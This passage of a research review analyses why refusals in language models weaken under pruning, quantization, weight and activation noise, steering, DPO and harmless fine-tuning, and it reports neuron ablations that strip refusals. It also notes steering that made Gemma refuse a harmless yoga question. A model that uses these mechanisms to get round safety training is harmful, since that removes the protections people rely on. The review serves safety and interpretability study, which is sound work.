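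Their work on internal features helps address whether compression affects both sides equally. In the image encoders of two smaller models, they matched features before and after compression and measured the cosine between each pair. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the average was 0.47 after 50% Wanda pruning and 0.73 after four-bit rounding. In BLIP-VQA, the averages were 0.10 and 0.69. Pruning therefore rotated the features as well as shrinking many of them. Uniform shrinking would preserve the sign of a margin, whereas rotation can change each contribution by a different amount. But these measurements come from questions about color and size, so they don't show what happened to the terms behind a refusal.

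A different approach protects part of the network from pruning. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) modified Probe Pruning, which runs a small part of each batch of inputs a few layers ahead to decide which channels (columns of a weight matrix) to keep. Their version compares activity in this trial run with stored activity from harmful and harmless prompts. If it more closely matches the activity from harmful prompts, the method keeps the channels most active on those prompts.

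With 30% of its channels removed, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of test prompts under this method, 38% under ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% under random pruning. The gain was smaller in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a relative increase of 13% in refusals over Probe Pruning. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the method also reduced missed refusals from 16.9% to 9.2%, counting a refusal as missed when the unpruned model refused and the pruned model did not.

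The channels' activity is a squared magnitude, so it doesn't distinguish channels that support refusal from channels that oppose it. Patel and colleagues didn't measure opposing contributions. The method may have worked by preserving the supporting side, by preserving both sides in proportion, or by keeping a small set of channels that refusal depends on, with no balance involved.

### Noise in weights and activations

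*Aligned but Fragile* compares rounding with noise in a single model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, disturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways. They rounded its weights to four bits, rounded its activations (the numbers passed between layers) as well, or added Gaussian noise, meaning normally distributed random numbers, to one or the other. They also tracked general damage through perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and through average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks. Part of their results:

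| Disturbance | Perplexity | Accuracy | Harmful answers (HarmBench classifier) | Harmful answers (Llama Guard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| Four-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| Weight noise, mildest level | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Activation noise, 8% | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% |
| Weight noise, strongest level | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% |
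| Activation noise, 10% | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% |
| Four-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% |

The two right-hand columns come from different automatic judges of the same answers. Every disturbance raised the rate of harmful answers according to both judges and also damaged the model's other abilities. At accuracies near 60%, the two kinds of noise led to broadly similar rates of harmful answers, and near 56%, activation noise and rounding led to almost identical rates. That looks like general damage that affects refusal along with everything else. Four-bit weights are the exception, because they lowered accuracy about as much as the mildest weight noise but added about ten percentage points of harmful answers, compared with three or four for the noise.

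Rounding errors depend on the weights, so they could fall more heavily on one side of a margin than independent noise would. But Liu, Wu and colleagues didn't measure either side, and the judges' results don't explain why four-bit weights did more harm. Rounding can also bring back knowledge that developers trained a model to forget. Liu, Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz as an earlier finding that injected activation noise degrades safety guardrails.

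They also found that pruning scores, including Wanda's, poorly predicted which layers were sensitive. To measure sensitivity, they added noise to one layer at a time, or rounded it, and recorded how much worse the model did on safety examples. The most sensitive layers were often not the ones with the highest pruning scores. The effect of deleting something is separate from the effect of a small error in it, as it is for a cancelling pair.

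Their remedy is a few steps of training that test the model under disturbance. Each step adds a random change βv to the weights θ, subtracts the same change from the original weights, and compares the resulting losses f:

update direction = (f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)) / (2β) × v

Training then moves the weights slightly against this direction. The ordinary training loss depends only on outputs, so it is the same for a single contribution of +2 as for contributions of +12 and −10. A loss averaged over random weight changes can differ, because the two networks respond differently to those changes. Training on the averaged loss could in principle favor refusals with less cancellation.

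After the model had 100 ordinary training steps on safety examples, Llama Guard judged 5.7% of its answers harmful when it was undisturbed and 25.0% when its weights and activations had four bits. A short round of the new training, applied to the most sensitive layers, left the undisturbed rate unchanged and cut the four-bit rate to 17.7%. But when all layers were trained this way instead, the model gave exactly as many harmful answers under the strongest weight noise as before on all three measures, even though the method itself relies on random weight changes. Without a breakdown of the contributions before and after the new training, it is unclear whether it reduced any cancellation.

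Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, used a much larger disturbance. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer, usually to promote some concept. They instead added random vectors, three-quarters to twice the stream's average size, and tested models from several families on 100 harmful requests. The revised paper reports that this raised harmful compliance from 0% to 1–13%, depending on the model and prompt, while the first version reported 2–27%.

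In the first version's detailed tests, the relationship between vector strength and the effect differed between models. Very strong vectors made the answers incoherent, which the judge counted as safe. Steering worked best in early and middle layers and much less well in late ones. A random vector in a stream with thousands of dimensions has almost no component along the one direction that separates refusing from complying, so most of the effect probably came from how later layers processed the vector, and a vector added near the end passes through few of them.

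Vectors for harmless concepts did more harm than random ones, by 2 to 4 percentage points on one test prompt. None of these experiments separated supporting from opposing contributions. Since the vectors were about as large as the residual stream, the refusal margin withstood a very large disturbance in most requests that the models still refused.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found that refusal can be surprisingly stable under random changes to the weights. They drew a random direction d, scaled it in each layer i to the size of that layer's weights θᵢ, and moved the model along it:

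θᵢ + α × (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

With α = 0.1, for example, the change to each layer is a tenth as large as the layer's weights. At each of 20 values of α between −0.5 and 0.5, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the answers without standard refusal phrases.

Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. All four kept refusing when the changes to their weights were small, but beyond a certain size of change, refusals collapsed almost at once. Peng and colleagues call the range where refusals held the "safety basin". General ability instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually. Outside the basin the models still wrote fluently, so general breakdown doesn't explain the lost refusals. Larger models had wider basins.

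The VISAGE score, used to compare models, is the average over α of 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests that succeed. A high score requires both a safe original model and a wide basin. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored highest and Vicuna-7B lowest. All four models had refused at least 97.5% of a larger set of requests before any change, so their original refusal rates were of little use for predicting how much disturbance they could withstand.

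A basin shows that refusal survives small random weight changes, but its shape doesn't reveal how the refusal margin arises. The refusal rate depends only on the sign of each margin. If a margin falls steadily from 2 to −2, the model refuses until the margin passes zero and then complies, so a smooth decline looks like a step. The basin's width depends on the size of the margin relative to the disturbance. A wide basin could mean little cancellation, or heavy cancellation spread over so many terms that the random errors average out. Peng and colleagues didn't measure contributions, so their result can't distinguish these cases. But the result makes it unlikely that refusals in these models rest on two or three large terms with independent errors and a tiny remainder.

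The basin seems to conflict with the results in *Aligned but Fragile*, where even mild noise raised harmful answers in one of the same models. The choice of requests may explain much of the difference. Peng and colleagues used requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused more than 99% of the time, so most margins were probably well above zero. In the later *Aligned but Fragile* tests, about a tenth of answers were harmful before any disturbance, which suggests that many other requests had margins barely above zero. Even a small disturbance pushes some of those below zero, so harmful answers rise gradually, with no flat region. The two teams also scaled their noise differently, so the levels aren't comparable.

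Later work has mostly reused the idea of the basin rather than questioned it. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures VISAGE in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct after fine-tuning with four methods. It reports that its own method gives a wider and deeper basin, with harmful answers increasing more slowly as the disturbance grows. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) averages over 100 random directions, although Peng and colleagues had found three to be enough, and also describes a sudden collapse at the basin's edge. Neither paper breaks the refusal margin into opposing terms.

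*AsFT* (2025) shows that the basin is wider in some directions than in others. The model stayed safe when its weights moved far along the line between their values before and after safety training, but it quickly became unsafe when they moved in directions associated with harmful behavior. Peng and colleagues had also found a flat region around Llama-2-7B-chat along the line toward its base model.

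Cancellation could produce this pattern. Suppose twelve contributions of +1 and ten of −1 leave a margin of 2. Independent errors of size s typically shift that margin by about 4.7s, but errors that all lower it shift it by 22s. With n contributions of equal size, the second shift is √n times the first, so the gap widens as the behavior spreads over more terms. The shifts are the same size when all twenty-two contributions are +1, but the margin is then 22, so they are a much smaller fraction of it. A random change to billions of weights will almost never line up with the worst case, while fine-tuning on harmful examples follows a direction computed to lower the refusal margin.

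## How fine-tuning adds an opposing term, and how later fine-tuning upsets it

Safety training starts from a network that already produces the unwanted output. Suppose contributions of +12 and −10 put a toxic next word ahead of a neutral one by 2, and developers want it to trail by 2. Training could delete the component that contributes +12, but the toxic word would then trail by 10, far more than necessary, and the model's predictions would change on every other text where the deleted component helps. Adding a contribution of −4 would give the desired margin and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The addition would also raise the cancellation ratio from 11 to 13.

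The smallest such change is spread across many weights. If a change of 1 in any of n weights shifts the margin by 1, then shifting the margin by 4 through one weight takes a squared change of 16, while moving all n weights by 4/n takes a total squared change of 16/n. Gradient descent spreads changes this way because it moves each weight in proportion to its influence on the margin. But some of these small changes will weaken the +12 instead of opposing it, so we have to measure how much new opposition comes from training.

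### Preference optimization and toxicity in GPT-2

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). If π is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation and π₀ is the original model's probability, the loss for a pair is

−log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how far the model has to move from the original. The bracket starts at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, a bracket of 20 lowers the loss to 0.13, and the pull on the weights drops to about a quarter of its initial strength. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so once the model prefers the right continuations, there is little pressure to remove whatever used to produce the wrong ones.

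Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, less toxic. They first trained a linear probe, a single direction in the residual stream that distinguishes toxic comments from others with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 MLP neurons whose output vectors were closest to that direction. Several of these vectors promote swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the residual stream lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

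DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every part of the trained network, including the toxic output vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons, however, activated less. A neuron activates when the residual stream points far enough along its input weights, and the trained model's stream had shifted consistently away from the regions where these neurons activate. Lee and colleagues call this shift an "offset".

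They traced the offset to tens of thousands of neurons in earlier layers, most of which are inactive on these prompts. The output vectors of these neurons had mostly moved in the opposite direction to the offset. Inactive neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations, as closed gates do in newer models. Multiplying the change in an output vector by a small negative number reverses its direction, so each neuron adds a little to the offset.

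To check that the toxic vectors could still work, Lee and colleagues edited seven of the toxic neurons so that they activated more easily and left the rest of the DPO-trained model unchanged. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about the same as before DPO, while perplexity stayed at 23.3. DPO had therefore kept the original capacity and suppressed it with a small shift. This was a deliberate edit to known neurons, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would have the same effect.

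In this account, the cancellation happens at the input of the toxic neurons. Suppose the original stream contributes +3 to one neuron's input and the offset contributes −4. The neuron then receives −1 and writes almost nothing, so there is no large toxic contribution to cancel at the output. A cancellation ratio calculated from contributions to the final margin would not reflect this balance.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and widespread because preference training penalizes KL divergence from the original model. This penalty compares output probabilities, so it restrains the weights only indirectly. They contrast their result with that of Jain and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks and found that training had added a "wrapper" in the late layers. Fine-tuning usually has no KL penalty, so the penalty may affect where the new term ends up more than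 whether the old ability survives.

### Four groups of neurons

A later paper co-written by Lee, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2024), found that quieting toxic neurons explains only part of DPO's effect. The study applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, then set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO values. This achieved 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in Llama and Gemma.

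The rest came from small shifts in activation across all MLP neurons. In each model, 52% to 58% of neurons wrote less along the toxic direction after DPO, and the others wrote more. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that wrote less into four groups, according to whether the output vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's average activation was positive or negative before DPO:

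| Output vector | Activation before DPO | Effect of DPO | Share in Llama-3.1-8B | Share in GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | Positive | Promotes toxicity less | 25.4% | 6.9% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Promotes toxicity less | 25.5% | 50.9% |
| Toward toxicity | Negative | Opposes toxicity more | 24.4% | 39.1% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Opposes toxicity more | 24.6% | 3.2% |

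A neuron that points away from toxicity can promote it when its activation is negative, because a negative activation reverses the neuron's output vector. In Llama, DPO changed both sides of the margin, with about half of these neurons weakening the toxic side and half strengthening the opposing side. The four groups of neurons contributed about equally to the reduction in toxicity.

Random shifts would also produce this even split. Half of Llama's neurons have negative activations, so about a quarter of the neurons would fall in each group by chance. In GPT-2, where 87% have negative activations, the two negative groups make up 90%. Yang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.001 in Llama) between the shift in a neuron's activation and how toxic its output vector is. DPO seems to slightly bias a large number of otherwise random shifts.

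Replacing activations group by group gives a better idea of how much the added opposition matters. In Llama, switching the two groups that promote toxicity less after DPO to their post-DPO activations lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.465. Also switching the two groups that oppose toxicity more lowered it to 0.278, close to the 0.241 reached by DPO. Strengthened opposition accounts for 86% of the total drop from these replacements in Llama, but only 19% to 46% in the other three models. These percentages could depend on the order in which the groups were replaced.

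Both studies found that DPO leaves the weights almost unchanged, keeps the toxic vectors and spreads its effect over a large part of the network. Their explanations of how this lowers toxicity differ. In the earlier account, the small weight changes shift the residual stream so that a few toxic neurons stay inactive. In the later account, by Yang and colleagues, most of the effect comes from what the other neurons write to the stream. To support this, they changed the activations of 55% of Llama's neurons by 1%, each in the direction that lowers toxicity, and matched DPO's score of 0.241 without any training.

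They conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, and that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back. Random disruptions are unlikely to, because their effects on so many tiny terms would mostly average out, but further training can shift many of those terms in the same direction.

### What an unrelated training step does

In a refusal margin, P − N, P is the total push toward refusing and N the total push toward complying. Both depend on the weights θ. One step of fine-tuning on some other task with loss L changes the weights by −η∇L, where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. To first order, P changes by −η∇P·∇L and N by −η∇N·∇L. The margin therefore changes by

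−η (∇P − ∇N) · ∇L

The difference between P and N stays the same only if training on the task changes both by equal amounts. The loss L doesn't require this, because it is a loss for solving math problems and contains neither P nor N.

Suppose the contributions supporting refusal (P) total 12, those opposing it (N) total 10, and each fine-tuning step lowers P by 0.03 and N by 0.01. The first step reduces P by 0.25% but reduces the margin, P − N, by 1%. After 100 steps, P and N are both 9 and the refusal is gone, although P is still three-quarters of its original size. The margin would shrink more slowly if N weakened in response to the drop in P, as happens in self-repair.

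The formula also applies without cancellation. A refusal that rests on a single contribution S changes by −η∇S·∇L and can also drift to zero, so the erosion of refusals doesn't by itself show that they depended on cancellation. Cancellation makes the problem worse if P and N depend on different weights, because a small relative change in either one is then a large relative change in the margin. If they depend on the same weights in the same way, their gradients largely cancel too.

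It is also unclear why an unrelated task should affect the margin at all. In a model with 8 billion weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/89,000, so a random gradient would barely touch either side. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove a general version of this and then argue that real training escapes it. If g is the task's gradient at the start and H is the Hessian of the task's loss, the weights after training for a time t have moved by approximately

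−t g + (t²/2) H g

The gradient turns as the weights move, so Hg may not be perpendicular to every direction that matters for safety, even if g is. If it isn't, the drift toward those directions grows as t². Springer and colleagues also assume that the starting model is already optimal for safety, so harm grows as the square of the drift, or t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply the early harm by 16.

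They proved this for short training times under stated conditions, but they didn't measure the turning itself because calculating the curvature of real models required too much computation. In two small language models, they measured how much the final weight changes overlapped with the directions to which safety was most sensitive. After full fine-tuning, this score distinguished most of the damaging datasets from the safer ones. It didn't reliably distinguish them after LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

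### Random drift or directed reversal

Later training could weaken a safety behavior by changing the weights at random until a small correction no longer works, or by moving them back toward their values before the correction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* summarizes the "elasticity" theory, which predicts that a model trained on far more ordinary text than safety data will move back toward its pretrained behavior when further training disturbs it.

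*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two explanations in networks small enough to interpret directly from their weights. Each two-layer network learns a logical formula, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true, or variables 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all true". Some neurons detect these clauses, and others suppress false alarms. The team made a network stop recognizing one clause, checked that it still recognized the others, and then trained it further on data that didn't include the erased clause.

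In many cases the network recovered the erased clause, meaning that it recognized at least 80% of the clause's examples within 60 rounds of training. When the clauses had no variables in common, this happened in 83% of networks that had unlearned by subtracting a "task vector", the weight change that strengthens knowledge of the clause, and in 46% of those that had unlearned by gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on that clause. Both methods had barely changed the weights. A third method trained a new network from scratch to imitate the old one on the other clauses only, and none of those networks recovered the erased clause.

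To find out how the clause returned, Kodama and colleagues took each neuron's weights for each clause and compared the change that would undo the erasure, d₀, with the change that later training made, d_f. The parallel fraction is the length of d_f's component along d₀ divided by the length of d_f. Clauses had four to eight variables, and random changes in that many dimensions would give average fractions of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the task-vector networks, training on unrelated clauses gave fractions of 0.99 to 1.00 for the erased clause. After gradient ascent, the fractions were 0.98 or 0.99 for the erased clause but as low as 0.77 for other clauses.

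Kodama and colleagues conclude that random drift doesn't explain the recovery well and that training tends to restore the original encoding. The result is strong evidence against purely random changes, but weaker evidence for reversal. The parallel fraction is the same whether weights move toward their old values or further away, although the clause's return suggests that they moved back. The variables in a clause also have identical roles, so training may tend to shift all their weights together, which would put d₀ and d_f along the same line whatever the cause. Training changed clause-detecting and suppressing neurons by similar amounts, so weaker suppression alone doesn't explain the clause's return.

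The evidence for reversal is weaker in language models. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defined two directions in the weight space of Qwen3-8B. The "danger" direction points from the original model to a copy trained on harmful answers, and the "safety" direction points from the original to a copy given additional safety training. They then fine-tuned the original on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a set of general instructions and answers. The weights moved steadily along the danger direction, while their movement along the safety direction stayed near zero.

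A simple reversal of safety training should have produced a negative value along the safety direction. But that direction represents a further round of safety training, not the one the developers had already given the model, so the model could still have returned to its state before that earlier round. The result does show that a model can become less safe without moving backward along every direction that would make it safer.

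Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain the drift with another first-order approximation. If θ′ is the model after one training step on an example z, and the other model, θ_d, is the harmful copy, then

(θ′ − θ) · (θ_d − θ) ≈ η [ L(z, θ) − L(z, θ_d) ]

An example therefore pushes the model toward the harmful copy to the extent that the harmful copy already predicts the example's answer better. This can happen even when the answer is harmless. A copy trained to comply with every request might also be better at predicting ordinary helpful replies, and training on those replies would then move the model toward it.

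The safety score started at about 5 and fell only to 4 while the drift was fastest. It then dropped below 1 even as the drift slowed. A steadily shrinking margin could produce this pattern, as it could at the edge of the safety basin.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Researchers can show that later training upsets a balance only by finding large opposing contributions to the refusal margin and showing that training changed them by different amounts. None of the following studies measured the totals on both sides, so their results might instead reflect ordinary forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites weights that an old ability depends on.

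Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned eight models on math problems and measured how often they gave harmful answers to harmful requests. Training on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with worked solutions, changed that rate by −0.4 to +14.2 percentage points, or about +5 on average. When the team instead trained the models to copy text from the same problems, the average change was −0.05 points, so exposure to math text alone doesn't explain the effect.

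The style of reasoning in the solutions also mattered. Training on one set of edited solutions, which took shortcuts such as looking for confirmation of a first guess or following only part of the instructions, increased harmful answers in all eight models. Training on a control set without these habits reduced harmful answers in five of the eight. In Qwen3-4B, harmful answers rose by 22.2 points with the shortcuts and fell by 5.7 points without them.

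To test whether refusal and math depend on the same neurons, Yan and colleagues switched off neurons that were more active when a model refused. Harmful answers rose by 13.3 points on average and math accuracy fell by 18.2 points. Switching off random neurons changed these rates by −2.2 and −7.3 points. In terms of the drift formula, shared neurons are one reason the gradient for a math task would affect refusals. But if math training reuses neurons that support refusal, P can fall without a large N. Ordinary forgetting therefore explains these results as well as cancellation does, and Yan and colleagues describe the effect as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

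The best current evidence for erosion comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They examined 138 versions of eight chat models that they had fine-tuned on five harmless datasets. In 84 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data caused most of this increase. Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, raising compliance by a median of 22 points. GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although GSM8K weakened them in OLMo-2-13B.

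Results for math data vary between studies. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas Cao and colleagues found that the same model kept refusing. The results presumably differ because of how the two teams trained and tested the model.

Cao and colleagues then asked whether the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally. They trained linear probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They read the residual stream at two positions: the last token of the request, and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, where the model computes the first token of its answer. The results, as shares of the separation between harmful and harmless requests in the original model, were:

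| Position | Versions that kept refusing (median) | Versions with weakened refusal (median) |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Just before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |

In a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, probes at the end of the request could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The separation was weaker on requests from sources the probes were not trained on, at 0.84 in the versions with weakened refusal, but this was much higher than the 0.46 just before the answer.

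These results make it unlikely that the models lost the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They could still have lost the ability to turn that distinction into a refusal, which would reduce P. The measurements fit this explanation better than a new push toward compliance on every request. Just before the answer, the representations of harmful requests moved toward the harmless side, while those of harmless requests stayed where they were. A uniform push along the probe's direction would have moved both. However, the probe would miss a push in another direction, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change they measured causes the loss of refusals.

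The signal also weakened before most of the behavior changed. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation just before the answer had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45, while compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. Margins that start well above zero would produce this delay with or without large opposing terms.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing that later fine-tuning upsets such a balance. They put models through extra safety training until the models gave no harmful answers on a benchmark of harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Afterwards, 59.6% of answers from the Llama-3.1-8B version with the most safety training were harmful. To see how the choice between refusing and complying formed, they used the logit lens, which applies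 the model's output step to the residual stream after each layer. They then compared the highest logit among refusal tokens with the highest among compliance tokens at each layer.

Before the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal logit overtook the compliance logit in the late layers. Afterward, the refusal logit still rose, but the compliance logit rose earlier and ended higher. We would expect this if P survives and N grows. It doesn't show that N was large before the harmless fine-tuning, since a new contribution of +3 toward compliance would also defeat a refusal that rested on a single contribution of +2. Guo and colleagues didn't measure how much each component contributed to either logit.

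They also copied the residual stream after the last layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. They take this as evidence that the last layer controls the switch. However, only the output step comes after that point, so we would expect nearly complete restoration wherever in the network the change had occurred.

They selected the 100 harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. After fine-tuning on these, the Llama model gave harmful answers 54.6% of the time, compared with 63.4% for random examples, so avoiding similar gradients helped only a little. With another selection method, the supposedly safer examples did slightly more damage than random ones. Either these rankings poorly predict (∇P − ∇N)·∇L in the drift formula, or much of the drift develops after the first step, as Springer and colleagues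 predict.

Guo and colleagues argue that general forgetting isn't the explanation, because other abilities suffered less. A Llama model trained on science questions dropped from 90.9% to 77.4% accuracy after training on the same 100 examples. But a refusal rate can collapse when many margins cross zero together, so it isn't directly comparable with accuracy on questions of varied difficulty. The safety-trained Llama model also forgot a lot in general, losing 16 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The Qwen2.5-7B version supports their argument better, because its harmful answers rose from 0% to 67.5% while its MMLU score fell by only 5 points.

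Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0% in both model families, so much of the models' ability to refuse must have survived. This quick recovery is consistent with fine-tuning having upset a balance between opposing contributions, but also with the models having partly forgotten how to refuse and relearned it easily. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples instead of 100, the Llama model scored 27.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so general forgetting is enough to explain its lost refusals.

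## Refusal as a contest between opposing parts

To tell whether a refusal rests on cancellation, researchers have to separate the contributions that raise the refusal margin from those that lower it. Most research on refusal has instead looked at the total. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average residual stream activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones at each layer and token position, then kept the resulting direction that controlled refusal best.

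Removing the part of the stream that lies along this "refusal direction" made the models answer many harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the directions differed mainly in how the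 refusals were worded. Removing the safety direction was more selective. It nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of requests that were unsuitable for other reasons, such as being incomplete or beyond their abilities.

These interventions don't show how a model reaches its position along a direction. Removing the direction from the stream removes both the contributions that support refusal and any that oppose it, so the result is the same whether or not they were cancelling. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to measure what each component writes along the direction.

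### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for the individual MLP neurons responsible for refusal. They define the refusal margin F as the average logit of a few tokens that begin refusals, such as "Sorry", minus the average logit of a few that begin compliance, such as "Sure". For 94% to 100% of harmful prompts in three model families, the sign of F correctly predicted whether the model would refuse.

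They run the model on each harmful prompt and on a slightly altered copy in which it is less likely to recognize the harmful topic. Each neuron n then gets the score

Iₙ = cₙ × Δaₙ

where cₙ, the coupling, is how much one unit of the neuron's activation directly adds to F, and Δaₙ is the change in its activation between the two versions. A high score therefore requires a neuron that both responds to the harmful topic and affects the margin. A neuron that pushes equally hard toward compliance on both versions scores zero, however hard it pushes, so the method can miss much of the opposition to refusal.

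The 50 highest-scoring neurons in Qwen3-4B, out of 350,208, are all in the last seven of the model's 36 layers. Ablating these 50 lowered the refusal margin by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new prompts. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the margin by 0.2%. Copying the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested.

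Of the 50 neurons, 22 have a positive coupling and 28 have a negative one. Liu, Li and Wu say that the first group promotes refusal and the second suppresses compliance. A neuron with a negative coupling supports refusal when its activation is negative, as is common in gated MLPs, but pushes toward compliance when its activation is positive.

Liu, Li and Wu call this a "push-pull" arrangement, but if their description is right, both groups favor refusal. Ablating the two groups together lowered the margin by an amount within 12.6% of the sum of their separate effects. The effects would be nearly additive whichever way each group pushed, so this result doesn't confirm the description. The combined contribution is more informative because, before the model rescales the stream, the 50 neurons directly add 38.5 to the refusal side on average. As a whole, they strongly favor refusal, even if a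 few oppose it.

Ablating these neurons removed 37.9, almost exactly the predicted amount. Later parts of the network therefore barely compensated, whereas ablating GPT-2's name movers sets off strong self-repair. These neurons are so close to the output that few later layers could compensate. In Llama-3.2-3B, the measured loss was 11% larger than predicted for the top 50 neurons and 37% larger for the top 1,000, so changes later in the network added to the loss.

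### The missing opponent

If both groups favor refusal, the opposing contribution must come from elsewhere. According to Liu, Li and Wu, it comes from the tendency to comply that the model learned in pretraining, which the rest of the residual stream carries to the output. Post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat model, makes the 50 neurons oppose this tendency.

Their measurements suggest that this opponent is weak, at least in the average margin. Ablating the 50 neurons left 36% of the margin, so the rest of the network still contributed toward refusal overall. Splitting the network into these 50 neurons and everything else gives contributions of 64% and 36%, both positive, and a cancellation ratio of 1. In a separate test, ablating the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons lowered the margin by 120% of its original size, reversing its sign. That split gives contributions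 of +120% and −20%, for a ratio of 1.4. These percentages include any changes the ablations caused in later layers, and a finer division of "everything else" could still reveal large opposing terms.

A comparison of Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training also fits poorly with the idea of a strong opponent. The margin was about +4 in the base model and +16 in the chat model, so post-training strengthened an existing lean toward refusal. The largest weight changes were all in the attention layers, and none involved the 50 neurons identified in that model. Liu, Li and Wu conclude that post-training mostly sends safety signals through existing neurons.

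### Refusing in other words

The effect of ablating the 50 neurons on Qwen3-4B's answers depends on which of two tests we consult:

| | Large test | Small test |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 520 from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests | The 14 that the intact model refused, out of the 16 used to find the neurons |
| Possible labels | Refusal, warning, unclear, compliance | Refusal, compliance |
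| Changed answers | 296 became warnings, 96 became unclear, 3 became compliant | 12 became compliant |

In the large test, the model mostly stopped using its stock refusal ("I'm unable to assist with that request") and instead explained that the act was illegal and described its possible consequences. Only three answers (0.6%) complied, and all three contained disclaimers. In the small test, the model complied with 86% of the requests it had originally refused.

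The labels probably explain most of this difference. A warning that an act is illegal contains no stock refusal phrase, so a two-way test may count it as compliance. If we count all 395 changed answers in the large test as compliance, its rate is 76%, and the small test's 14 prompts are too few to distinguish that from 86%. The small test also used the same prompts that were used to choose the neurons, where the margin fell somewhat more than on new prompts, and it covered only the first 60 tokens of each answer.

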